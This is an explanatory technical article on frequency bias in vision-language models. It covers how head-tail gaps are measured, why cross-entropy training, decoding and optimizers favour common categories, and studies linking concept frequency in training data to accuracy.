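# Frequency bias in multimodal models: why common visual categories win and what reweighting, data balancing and conditioning achieve

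## What frequency bias is and how it is measured

Frequency bias is a trained model's tendency to do better on, or output more often, the categories that were common in its training data. Multimodal models, which connect images with text, learn from collections in which a few categories, such as people, cars and dogs, appear very often and most appear rarely. A category can be anything chosen for counting, such as an object class, an attribute like colour, a medical finding or an aspect of a description.

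In *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that writes text about images, on a driving scene with a clearly visible bollard (a short post that keeps vehicles off a pavement). The model called the bollard a "traffic light", naming a common piece of street furniture instead of the rarer object that a driver would have to steer around. According to *Semantic-Drive* (2025), object detectors often label wheelchairs "pedestrians" or "cyclists", partly because they look alike. Sometimes a model leaves the object out instead of mislabelling it. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for assistants to blind users, uses the term "evidence omission" for answers that leave out critical information visible in the image.

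### Two kinds of model and what people ask of them

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines a vision-language model broadly, as a function that takes visual and textual inputs and returns text, scores or structured predictions. Two designs matter for frequency bias.

A contrastive model, of which OpenAI's CLIP is the best known, has one encoder for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, and training pulls the vector of an image towards the vector of its own caption and away from the other captions in the same batch. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss for image $i$ is

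$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling constant. The loss is small when the true caption beats its rivals, and a matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. To classify a picture, a user writes "a photo of a ..." once for each candidate class and takes the text with the highest similarity. Retrieval runs the other way, ranking a collection of images against a query. A contrastive model writes nothing. It can only rank the texts or images that someone offers it.

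A generative vision-language model produces text. It usually consists of an image encoder (often CLIP's), a language model, and a small connector that converts image features into a form the language model can process. It is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) from the image and the preceding text. Developers typically start with already trained parts, then train them further on captioned images and on instructions with example answers. A generative model therefore depends on at least two visual training sets, the encoder's and its own, and a category can be common in one but rare in the other.

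People ask such models for several kinds of description. In captioning, the model describes the whole image in one or more sentences and chooses what to mention. In region-level captioning, it describes one part of the image, such as the object inside a red rectangle in Hu and colleagues' prompt. In referring expression generation, it describes one object so that a reader can tell it from its neighbours. If there are three dogs, "the dog with the blue collar" might be enough, but "the dog" is not. An attribute that all the candidates share doesn't help the reader, however often it appears in training captions.

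### Failing to recognise and failing to mention

LLaVA may have written "traffic light" because its image features did not distinguish a bollard from other street furniture. That would be a recognition error, meaning the model cannot tell from the image that the rare category is present. Or the features may have distinguished the bollard, but the language model still produced a more familiar word, which would be a selection error. Both errors produce the same output but need different fixes. Prompting for a category or shifting the model's word probabilities can correct a selection error. Neither can correct a recognition error, which requires better image features and so usually more or different training images.

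A description alone cannot show why a model left out an object. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) separates "detection errors" from misidentifications, and counts a detection error when a model misses an object that appears in the human reference description. In one of its images, an older captioning model leaves out a flashlight that Google's Gemini names. The older model may have failed to detect the flashlight, or its features may have registered it without the caption mentioning it.

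In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) froze the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 and trained a linear classifier on the features from its last layer to identify the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The classifier got 77.1% right. When LLaVA answered in its own words, 22.8% of its answers contained the correct class name.

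That comparison somewhat favours the classifier, which had labelled examples of every class and chose from only 1,000 names. LLaVA answered freely, and "dog" counted as wrong when the label was a breed, although calling a beagle a "dog" is itself a case of the model choosing the more common word. In a fairer test, Zhang and colleagues scored each of the 1,000 names by its probability under the model, adjusted for how probable the name was without the image. LLaVA then reached 47.6%, still roughly 30 points below the classifier trained on its features.

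The shortfall grows as classes become rarer. LLaVA correctly classified 82.7% of images from classes that occurred more than 10,000 times in its own training data, but only 3.0% of images from classes that occurred fewer than 10 times. The accuracy of its CLIP encoder did not correlate with these counts. Much of LLaVA's trouble with rare classes therefore seems to come from selecting the right class rather than recognizing it.

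Omissions in captions partly have a similar explanation. In *PatchGate*, Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) divided each image into patches and passed the model's internal state for each patch through the model's output layer, which converts that state into word probabilities. They scored each object word by the highest probability it reached in any patch. Among objects that LLaVA-1.5's captions had not mentioned, a visible object outscored an absent one about 89% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When the researchers boosted well-supported words during caption writing and damped poorly supported ones, the share of visible objects mentioned rose from 49.4% to 56.0% without retraining. They did not sort the objects by training frequency, so the result shows that models omit objects they have detected, but not whether they omit rare objects most often.

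The pattern extends beyond LLaVA and beyond naming objects. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved accuracy in four model families just by masking the image to highlight regions that the models' deeper layers already treated as evidence. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models between them judged 78 unsafe images to be safe, yet in 61 of those cases they correctly answered a direct question about what was in the picture. The other 17 look more like recognition errors.

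### Head, tail and the average that hides them

The first step in measuring frequency bias is to count how often each concept appears in the data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for 4,029 concepts in large image-text collections. They searched the captions for each concept's name, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and defined the concept's frequency as the number of pairs in which both searches found it. Checking both was useful because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and its caption had no concept in common.

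Over two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies. Researchers call such data long-tailed. The few most frequent categories form the head, and the many infrequent ones form the tail. Eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird are all far out in the tail. The head-tail gap is performance on head categories minus performance on tail categories, with both measured the same way.

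Researchers have to choose where the head of a distribution ends and the tail begins. In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) drew this line by share of data. They counted nouns, objects, pairs of objects and ways of asking a question in the instruction data for LLaVA-1.5. On average, about 97% of the entries fell in the tail, which accounted for only about 14% of the training examples. A different line would give a different gap between head and tail, so gaps from two studies are comparable only if both studies draw the line in the same place.

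The word "rare" can also mean different things. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a class that appears exactly once in a crowded image, regardless of how often the class appears in training. The objects in its test are also tiny, with a median bounding box of 0.65% of the image. Small objects are difficult regardless of frequency because a contrastive model compresses the whole image into one vector. A study that doesn't separate size from frequency can mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

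Suppose a test set has 900 images of common things and 100 of rare things, and a model gets 95% of the common ones right and 40% of the rare ones. The micro average counts every example equally, so it is (855 + 40)/1,000 = 89.5%, which makes the model look good. The macro average counts every category equally, so with "common" and "rare" as the two categories, it is (95% + 40%)/2 = 67.5%. The head-tail gap is 95 − 40 = 55 points. The same averages can be calculated for many categories, and published results often show a difference between them. *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) reports a micro score of 0.323 and a macro score of 0.219 for the same model on the same 14 labels.

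### Scores for generated text

Those two figures are F1 scores. Precision $P$ is the share of the categories a model mentions that are present, and recall $R$ is the share of the categories present that it mentions. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. For free text, software or a person must first identify which categories each description mentions. A rare category that the model never names correctly has an F1 of zero, which lowers the macro average but has little effect on the micro average.

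Captioning research relies more on overlap with reference texts. CIDEr compares the short word sequences in a model's caption with those in several human captions of the same image, giving less weight to sequences that appear in the captions of many images. METEOR matches the words in a model's caption to those in a reference, counting shared stems and synonyms as matches. Its score combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall, and is reduced when the matched words are in a different order.

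Both scores depend on what the people who wrote the references chose to mention. Standard captions, as Alquwayfili and colleagues point out, typically describe the dominant scene and often overlook small or underrepresented objects. Suppose five people caption a street photograph. Four write some version of "a car waits at a crossing", and one mentions a bollard. A model that produces the usual phrase agrees with four references, while one that mentions the bollard instead agrees with only one. CIDEr gives less weight to common phrases, which helps the second model a little, but only because one reference contains the word "bollard". If none did, correctly mentioning it would gain nothing and would make the caption less similar to the references.

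Counting findings instead of words does not fully solve this problem. *RadMatch* (2026) scored a fixed report that lists only normal findings regardless of the image, and so has zero recall on every abnormality. On abdominal CT scans, no report-writing model beat it, because the models' unsupported findings lowered their scores at least as much as their correct findings raised them.

### Rarity, importance and the test for a remedy

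A category's rarity in a dataset does not determine its importance, which depends on who needs the description and what for. *Focus Where It Counts* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a street crossing described for someone with low vision. A human annotator ranked the crosswalk first, then the traffic light, then people and a bicycle, but LLaVA's caption began with the people. These are all common objects, so a caption can get its priorities wrong even when no rare category is involved. Many rare objects also don't matter to someone crossing a road. *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, assesses a clip's safety and rarity separately. Rarity and importance do coincide in some fields, and radiology is the standard example. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), one model failed to report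 a large pneumothorax (air around the lung) that the others described.

A macro average weights every category equally, so a wormsnake counts as much as a wheelchair. A higher macro score therefore indicates better performance on rare categories, but not necessarily on important ones. To measure performance on important categories, evaluators have to choose them and score them separately.

To judge whether a remedy for frequency bias worked, we need to know whether performance on rare categories (the tail) improved, whether the gap between common and rare categories shrank, and how much performance on common categories (the head) fell. The worked example below shows why all three are needed. Each row starts from the same model, with 900 common and 100 rare images.

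| Outcome | Head | Tail | Micro average | Macro average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 67.5% | 55 points |
| Only the head improves | 97% | 40% | 91.3% | 68.5% | 57 points |
| The tail improves and the head slips | 93% | 60% | 89.7% | 76.5% | 33 points |
| Only the head gets worse | 80% | 40% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 40 points |

The result with the best micro average did not improve performance on rare categories. The performance gap between common and rare categories can shrink simply because the model gets worse at common ones, so a smaller gap alone does not show that the model has improved.

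Tail scores are also noisy, because there are few tail examples to test on. With 100 tail images and 40% correct, the standard error is about 5 points, compared with 0.7 points for the 900 common images. A tail gain of two or three points on a test that size could easily be luck.

Song and colleagues' results show that rebalancing training data can improve accuracy on rare content and still widen the gap between rare and common content. They thinned out over-represented training examples, synthesised new ones for the tail, and retrained LLaVA-1.5. On a science benchmark, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.0% on the fifth of questions with the rarest content and from 74.6% to 78.6% on the rest, so the gap grew from 6.1 points to 9.6.

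## Why training and decoding favour common categories

Even a model that fitted its training data perfectly would favour common categories. Part of the bias comes from the probabilities the standard loss rewards, and part from the decoding rule that turns them into words. Imperfect training adds to the bias because rare categories take longer to learn.

### What a perfectly trained model outputs

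Classifiers and captioners usually train with cross-entropy. The loss on one example is $-\log q(y\mid x)$, where $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label or next word $y$ for the image $x$. Suppose a share $p$ of the training images that look like $x$ carry the label "bollard" and the rest carry "traffic light". If the model gives "bollard" the probability $q$, its average loss on those images is

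$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. Cross-entropy therefore pulls the model's output towards $p(y\mid x)$, the true share of such images with label $y$. Bayes' rule splits that share into two factors:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The likelihood, $p(x\mid y)$, measures how typical the image is of the category. The prior, $p(y)$, is the category's share of the training data, and it multiplies the likelihood whatever the image shows.

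Let traffic lights make up 90% of the training examples and bollards 10%, and take a blurred image that is four times likelier under "bollard". The probability of a bollard is

$$\frac{0.1\times 4}{0.1\times 4+0.9\times 1}=0.31,$$

so "traffic light" wins with 0.69, although the image itself favours the bollard. With equal priors the bollard would have had 0.80. A rare category wins only when the evidence for it outweighs the ratio of the priors, here 9 to 1. For a category 1,000 times rarer than its rival, the image would have to be more than 1,000 times likelier under the rare category.

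"Traffic light" is still the best guess for making the fewest mistakes on data with the same mix, but it may be a bad guess when some mistakes matter more than others. If missing the rare category does harm $M$ and a false alarm does harm $F$, naming the common category has an expected harm of $0.31M$ and naming the rare one $0.69F$. Naming the rare one is better once $M/F$ exceeds $0.9/0.4=2.25$. That is a low threshold in radiology, where a false report of a pneumothorax might only lead to a second look, while a missed one might do the patient far more harm. Ordinary cross-entropy includes neither $M$ nor $F$, so a calibrated model, meaning one whose 31% predictions come true 31% of the time, can give the right probability and still be wrong for the purpose.

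Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that real models should get close to $p(y\mid x)$ wherever the correction to their confidence is easy to learn. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its loss just by being less confident, so training should already have removed that error. To test this, they sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and compared the share of answers in the largest group with the model's accuracy. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Models tuned further with reinforcement learning and models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably calibrated.

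All of those tests used text-only questions. LLaVA-1.5's instruction tuning is also next-token prediction, so the model is closer to the base models. The theory fits a captioner less well if developers have also tuned it by reinforcement learning.

The bollard example also treats the categories as mutually exclusive, but a street photograph can contain both a bollard and a traffic light, and its caption may mention only one. For a captioner, $p(y)$ therefore reflects how often people mention a category, which can be much less often than it is visible. If one in ten captions of street photographs with visible bollards mentions them, a model trained on those captions will learn to mention them only about one time in ten, even if it recognises every bollard.

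### Turning probabilities into words

Decoding, the step that picks the words, can turn a moderate imbalance into a total one. Suppose 60% of the reference captions for some kind of object give its location, 30% its colour and 10% its shape, and a model has learned exactly those shares. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option at each step, so if the aspect is chosen in a single step, the model gives the location every time, even though 40% of the references give colour or shape. Sampling, which draws each option with its own probability, would reproduce the 60/30/10 split.

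Greedy decoding is still the better choice if the score is agreement with one randomly chosen reference, because always giving the location succeeds 60% of the time, while sampling succeeds $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=46\%$ of the time. More generally, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that picking the most probable output is the right rule for a loss that treats every wrong output as equally wrong.

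Greedy decoding suits questions with a single short answer. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) proves that it is optimal for such questions under a condition on the answer distribution, and finds the same in experiments with Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. Among 177 questions that greedy decoding got right and sampling got wrong, most had numerical answers, and more than half of those sampled numbers were off by over 20%. Descriptions are different because statements about location, colour and shape can all be correct at once.

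*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) measured how decoding amplifies frequency bias in German-to-English translation, where male pronouns are more common than female ones in the training text. It compared sampling with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial sentences at each step. Sampling recovered 35% of the uses of "she" in the reference translations, while beam search recovered 4%.

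The comparison is flawed because, to give both systems the same BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations), the researchers trained the beam-search model for only a third of one pass through the data, so it may not have learned the rarer pronoun yet. Their fully trained models are better evidence. With these, beam search favoured the more common pronoun in both directions. It raised the share of female pronouns in translation into German, where "sie" (she, they or you) is more common than "er" (he), and the share of male pronouns in translation into English. However, the fully trained model scored 14 BLEU points lower with sampling than with beam search.

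The order in which a model generates words can matter too. Diffusion language models can fill in words in any order, not just from left to right. *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026) tested one, LLaDA, on prompts where it gave a character about equal odds of being male or female. Under a rule that favours the most confident predictions, the character was male 55% of the time when LLaDA filled in one token per step and 80% when it filled in four. When LLaDA was made to fill in the gender first, the male share was 51–52%, even at four tokens per step.

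Neither experiment involved images, but the amplification requires only that some outputs are more likely than others and that decoding favours the most likely ones. Captioners that use greedy decoding or beam search meet both conditions. Longer captions weaken the effect because they have room to mention location, colour and shape.

Rare objects also lose out when they have several names. A category's total probability is the sum over all the phrasings that express it, which Nakkiran and colleagues write as

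$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x),$$

where $B_x$ sorts each possible output $z$ into a category $k$. Decoding, however, picks one phrasing. Suppose "bollard", "post" and "pillar" have probabilities of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and "traffic light" has 0.45. The short post is ahead as a category, by 0.55 to 0.45, yet greedy decoding writes "traffic light".

Reinforcement learning can build the same preference into the model's weights. If a right answer is rewarded with one and a wrong answer with zero, the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the most likely answer. Even sampling would then no longer recover the original shares. This fits the observation in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) that training with such rewards worsens calibration.

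### Why rare categories take longer to learn

So far the model has had perfect knowledge of its training data. In practice, rare categories contribute less to each training step, and the model fits them later. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy problem in which each class has one parameter $w_k$, a squared error and a weight equal to its frequency $\pi_k$. Gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ shrinks the error by the same factor at every step:

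$$w_k^{(t)}=(1-\alpha\pi_k)^t\,w_k^{(0)}.$$

With a step size of $\alpha=1$, a class that makes up 10% of the data has 0.5% of its initial error left after 50 steps, while a class that makes up 0.1% has 95% left. A larger step speeds up learning of the rare class, but too large a step makes the most common class unstable. At $\alpha=10$, the common class has no error left after one step, and the rare class still has about 61% after 50.

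Kunstner and colleagues found the same delay in learning rare classes when every step used the whole dataset, so the delay doesn't require random sampling, which leaves a rare class out of most batches. It depends on the size of the rare class's contribution to the gradient, and drawing the batches differently won't remove it unless that changes the class proportions.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, strongly affects how fast a model learns rare categories. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so parameters with small gradients move about as fast as those with large ones. Sign descent simplifies Adam by keeping only the direction of each gradient. For a simple dataset in which all examples of a class are identical, Kunstner and colleagues proved that the loss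 on class $k$ falls as $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient descent, where $\pi_k$ is the class's frequency and $t$ is training time. A class 1,000 times rarer than another therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

Their experiments agree with the theory. They extended MNIST, which has about 5,000 images of each handwritten digit, with roughly 10,000 artificial classes of five images each, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam progressed on both. On ImageNet, the two optimizers performed similarly when the classes were equal in size, but not when the $k$th most common class appeared in proportion to $1/k$. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent.

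Word frequencies are described well by Zipf's law, under which the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. In *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, Kunstner and Bach (2025) studied a simple next-word model with squared loss. They showed that under Zipf's law, the number of gradient-descent steps needed for a good fit grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. With sign descent, it grows with the square root of vocabulary size, which means about 100 times fewer steps at common vocabulary sizes. When frequencies fall much faster than $1/k$, however, gradient descent scales better.

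Most of these results concern training loss and speed, and a faster start does not necessarily lead to a smaller final gap between common and rare classes. Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, trained classifiers on small photographs after removing most of the cars. Over the first 30 iterations, the accuracy gap between the other classes and cars averaged 6.9 points with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 3.6 with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and 1.9 with Muon, a newer optimizer that equalises the size of an update across the directions of a weight matrix. Accuracy reached 99% on both groups soon after iteration 40.

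The difference lasted longer when the same researchers trained a small language model, which is a harder task. The loss on the rarest 5% of tokens rose throughout the experiment under SGD, but under AdamW and Muon it rose at first and then fell. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Adam and Muon both learned common facts well, but Muon learned rare ones better.

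Adam can also bias a model against rare words. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, points out that a rare word produces one large gradient when it appears and many small gradients in the opposite direction while it is absent. The large gradient immediately inflates Adam's running average, which shrinks that step. The average then decays while the word is absent, so the small steps that lower the word's probability grow. As a result, the probability can settle below the word's true frequency, and lowering the learning rate does not help.

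Adam greatly underestimates a rare word's probability when the word is absent for longer than the optimizer's memory, which is about 20 steps at one common setting ($\beta_2=0.95$) and 1,000 at another ($\beta_2=0.999$). In Kar's small synthetic language model, Adam typically gave rare words about 7% of the probability their frequency warranted at $\beta_2=0.95$ and 94% at $\beta_2=0.999$.

The optimizer result is less of a concern for captioners because developers train nearly all language models with Adam or a relative of it, and so already avoid the worst delays that Kunstner and colleagues describe. Some researchers still use SGD for work on images. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), for example, used it in *CUE* to fine-tune CLIP on long-tailed data. Kar's bias is negligible for all but the rarest words in pretraining, where a batch holds millions of tokens, but it could matter when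 developers fine-tune a captioner on small batches. All these results concern the frequency of tokens or classes, which is not the same as the frequency of a captioner's categories, because a rare name may consist of word pieces that are common elsewhere.

### Weak features and minority collapse

Faster optimization doesn't make up for a lack of examples. A model trained on five pictures of an object can fit all five by their backgrounds and fail on the sixth. *Long-tailed Recognition with Model Rebalancing* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical bounds on test error that formalize this concern, since they are looser for classes with few examples.

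Imbalanced training can damage features a model has already learned. Zhang, Shang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 100 classes, the largest with 100 times as many images as the smallest. The model then misclassified many images it had previously got right, especially in classes with few training images. In most of the new errors, it chose a related category. Heat maps showed that the image regions behind its predictions had shifted away from the object.

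In an extreme case, a classifier cannot tell rare classes apart at all. Its last layer holds one vector per class, and it picks the class whose vector best matches the image's features. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) analyses this layer by treating the features beneath it as free to take any values within a size limit. When all classes have the same number of examples, the best solution spreads the class vectors as far apart as possible, at equal angles. When some classes have $R$ times as many examples as the others, the large classes dominate the loss, and the vectors of the small classes move closer together as $R$ grows.

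When $R$, the ratio of large-class to small-class size, passes some threshold, the small classes' classifier vectors coincide, and the model gives all these classes the same probability whatever the image shows. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. They proved that the vectors converge as $R$ goes to infinity. They found the finite threshold through numerical solutions and confirmed it by training two kinds of image classifier on ten-class datasets. In a further experiment, they fixed the small classes at five or six images each and added images only to the large ones. At $R=1{,}000$, test accuracy on the small classes had fallen, though their training data had not changed. Collecting more data indiscriminately can therefore reduce accuracy on rare classes.

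The theory assumes one label per image, very long training, a penalty on large weights and at least as many feature dimensions as classes. Captioners break several of these assumptions. Developers usually train them for only a few passes over the data, and the smaller LLaVA-1.5 chooses among about 32,000 tokens using features with 4,096 dimensions. Complete collapse is therefore unlikely, although Fang and colleagues found the vectors of rare classes crowding together well below the threshold. A linear classifier could still separate most ImageNet classes using LLaVA's last-layer features, so those features had clearly not collapsed. Contrastive models may be less prone to collapse, partly because they compare each image with the captions in its batch rather than with a fixed list of classes.

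### What the theory predicts for remedies

In the 90/10 example, suppose the model can extract only one cue from an image. In the first case, the cue appears in 80% of rare images and 20% of common ones, so it is four times as likely in a rare image. The model either keeps the training prior or corrects it to treat both categories as equally likely. It then names the more probable category, guessing if they tie.

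| Cue in rare / common images | Prior | Head | Tail | Micro average | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | Training | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 80% / 20% | Corrected | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% / 50% | Training | 100% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| 50% / 50% | Corrected | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% / 5% | Training | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With the training prior, a selection error (the informative cue) and a recognition error (the useless one) give identical results, but correcting the prior separates them. If the features distinguish the rare category, the macro average rises from 50% to 80%, while the result for the head category falls by 20 points. If they don't, the head-tail gap still closes completely, but the macro average stays at 50% because the model is guessing. Better features help both groups. The last row needs no correction because a cue that is 19 times likelier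 under the rare category outweighs the 9-to-1 prior.

The standard correction is logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each category's training frequency from its score. It assumes that each category looks the same in training and in use. Luo and colleagues warn that it usually fails when images have several labels, as most photographs used for captioning do.

Conditioning a model to describe shape removes the competition with location and colour, so the 60/30/10 split no longer matters. The prior over shapes still applies, though. If the features contain no information about a particular object's shape, the most likely output is the most common shape for objects of that kind, and only more or better training examples can change that.

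## Studies that compare training frequency with accuracy

How much a model gains from extra examples of a concept depends on how many it has already seen. Udandarao and colleagues measured this by comparing how often concepts occur in training data with how well models handle them. They examined five datasets, ranging from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and 34 models. Ten were CLIP models, which they tested on classification and retrieval, and the other 24 were text-to-image models.

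### Counting concepts

The 4,029 concepts came from 27 evaluation tasks. In the 17 classification tasks, a concept is a class name, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth". In the two retrieval tasks and eight image-generation tasks, it is a noun from a caption or prompt.

To search the captions, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form, so that "dogs" counts as "dog". If a concept's name had several words, a caption had to contain all of them, though not necessarily side by side. To search the images, they used RAM++, a tagging model that takes a short description of a concept and estimates how likely an image is to show it. They accepted a tag only if its probability was above 0.7, because they preferred missing some true examples to counting false ones.

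This strict count, which requires both searches to agree, probably misses many pairs. The list of the rarest concepts in LAION-400M, the largest collection, includes the eel, the ladle and the Scottish terrier, each with at most 9,489 pairs. That seems low for a well-known dog breed in 400 million web images. The counts are more reliable for ranking concepts than for estimating how many pairs contain each one.

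### The log-linear relation

Udandarao and colleagues grouped concepts by frequency and averaged each model's accuracy within each group. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time frequency grew by a constant factor. If $n$ is a concept's frequency, accuracy is approximately

$$A(n)\approx a+b\log_{10}n,$$

where $b$ is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase. The table gives their classification results for three of the models. CC-12M is a collection of 12 million pairs, and the smaller model has the same design in both columns.

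| Concept frequency | CC-12M, smaller model | LAION-400M, smaller model | LAION-400M, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5% | 51.8% | 60.4% |
| 1–10 | 25.6% | 52.1% | 58.9% |
| 10–100 | 32.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 45.7% | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 57.1% | 70.7% | 76.7% |

For the smaller LAION-400M model, accuracy rises by 18.6 points between the second row and the last, while frequency rises 1,000-fold, so $b$ is about 6.2. The individual steps are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points, so the straight line is only an approximation. With a slope of 6.2, adding 900 pairs to a concept that has 100 raises accuracy by 6.2 points. The next 6.2 points require 9,000 new pairs, and the 6.2 after that require 90,000.

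The formula also predicts what happens to the gap between a common concept with $n_h$ pairs and a rare one with $n_t$:

$$A(n_h)-A(n_t)\approx b\log_{10}\frac{n_h}{n_t}.$$

Doubling the whole collection doubles the number of pairs for every concept, so each gains about 1.9 points and the gap between common and rare concepts stays the same. Adding 9,000 new pairs for a single concept raises its accuracy by 6.2 points if it had 1,000 pairs, but by only 0.2 points if it had 100,000. On this relation, narrowing the gap requires adding data specifically for rare concepts.

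In practice $a$ and $b$ are not fixed. On concepts with 1 to 10 training examples, the same model design reached 25.6% accuracy after training on CC-12M and 52.1% after training on LAION-400M. The comparison is rough because the two groups contain different concepts, but the 26.5-point difference suggests that features learned from common things help with rare ones. Model size had much less effect on the gap between rare and common concepts. The larger LAION-400M model was 6.8 points more accurate on the rarest counted concepts and 5.9 points more accurate on the most common ones, so the gap shrank only from 18.6 points to 17.8.

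The relation breaks down for the rarest concepts and for some of the most common ones. On LAION-400M, the models did about as well on concepts with a count of zero as on those with 1 to 10 pairs, most likely because the strict search had missed examples. On two smaller datasets, CC-12M and CC-3M, accuracy dipped for some concepts with more than 10,000 pairs. Udandarao and colleagues attribute the dips to words with several meanings, such as "watch" and "bear", and to broad words such as "dog", which cover a wide range of pictures.

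Retrieval followed the same pattern as classification. For image generators, automatic aesthetic scores also rose with frequency, but human ratings from an earlier benchmark were inconsistent. The researchers therefore ran a small study in which six people judged whether Stable Diffusion's portraits of 360 public figures resembled the person named. The likenesses improved log-linearly with how often the name occurred in captions.

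### Rare names and rare things

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a similar link between frequency and accuracy in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*. They searched only captions, but included synonyms supplied by ChatGPT, because a sneaker may appear as a "running shoe" or a "trainer". A second language model then discarded captions in which the word meant something else, such as "tiger shark" or "Tiger Woods" when counting tigers. CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet reached 80%, but its accuracy was below 10% on some classes, including the night snake, one of ImageNet's rarest classes in LAION.

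The researchers also tested chatbots and image generators on a random sample of the rare concepts. Taken together, GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL failed on more than half of the sampled concepts, and LLaVA-1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL failed on all of them. The tests of these 2023 systems were only qualitative and included no matched set of common concepts, so they illustrate the problem but do not measure its size.

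A common object can have a rare name. In LAION, for example, "ATM" is ten times as frequent as "cash machine", and a contrastive model compares the image with whichever name the user types. Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most frequent synonym, after removing synonyms that might be confused with another class. This does not change the image encoder, so any improvement must come from a better match between the existing image features and the text.

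Using common synonyms for class names takes little effort, and it raised accuracy on both frequent and rare classes. The tail here is the least frequent 20% of classes in each of nine test sets. With a model trained on LAION-400M, average accuracy rose from 65.7% to 67.8% on the head and from 52.5% to 56.9% on the tail, which cut the gap from 13.2 points to 10.9. Nearly all of that narrowing comes from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes and therefore only two in the tail, where tail accuracy rose by 18 points. Across the other eight test sets, the synonyms helped head and tail about equally, with average gains of 2.5 points on the head and 2.6 on the tail. With a model trained on the larger LAION-2B, the gains on those eight sets were 1.9 points on the head and 1.6 on the tail.

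Parashar and colleagues also trained a classifier on 500 retrieved images per class. It was even more accurate on head classes (72.5%) but no more accurate on tail classes (56.0%), so the gap grew to 16.5 points even though the classifier's training set was balanced.

### Other explanations for the trend

The more training examples a concept has, the more likely one of them is a near copy of a test image. To check whether this explained their result, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, then tested a CLIP model trained on the rest. Accuracy was substantially lower but still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. They found the same relation in a model trained on 30 million synthetic images and captions, whose mix of concepts differed from the web's. The synthetic data rule out some quirks of web captions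 as the cause, but they don't fully separate the effect of quantity from that of quality, because an image generator may draw rare concepts badly.

Neither check controls for how hard each concept is to recognize. Many of the rarest concepts are bird species, snake species or aircraft models, which are hard to tell from similar ones however many training images there are. A prairie warbler, for example, is easier to confuse with other categories than a goldfish is. Part of the trend could therefore be due to this similarity rather than to frequency.

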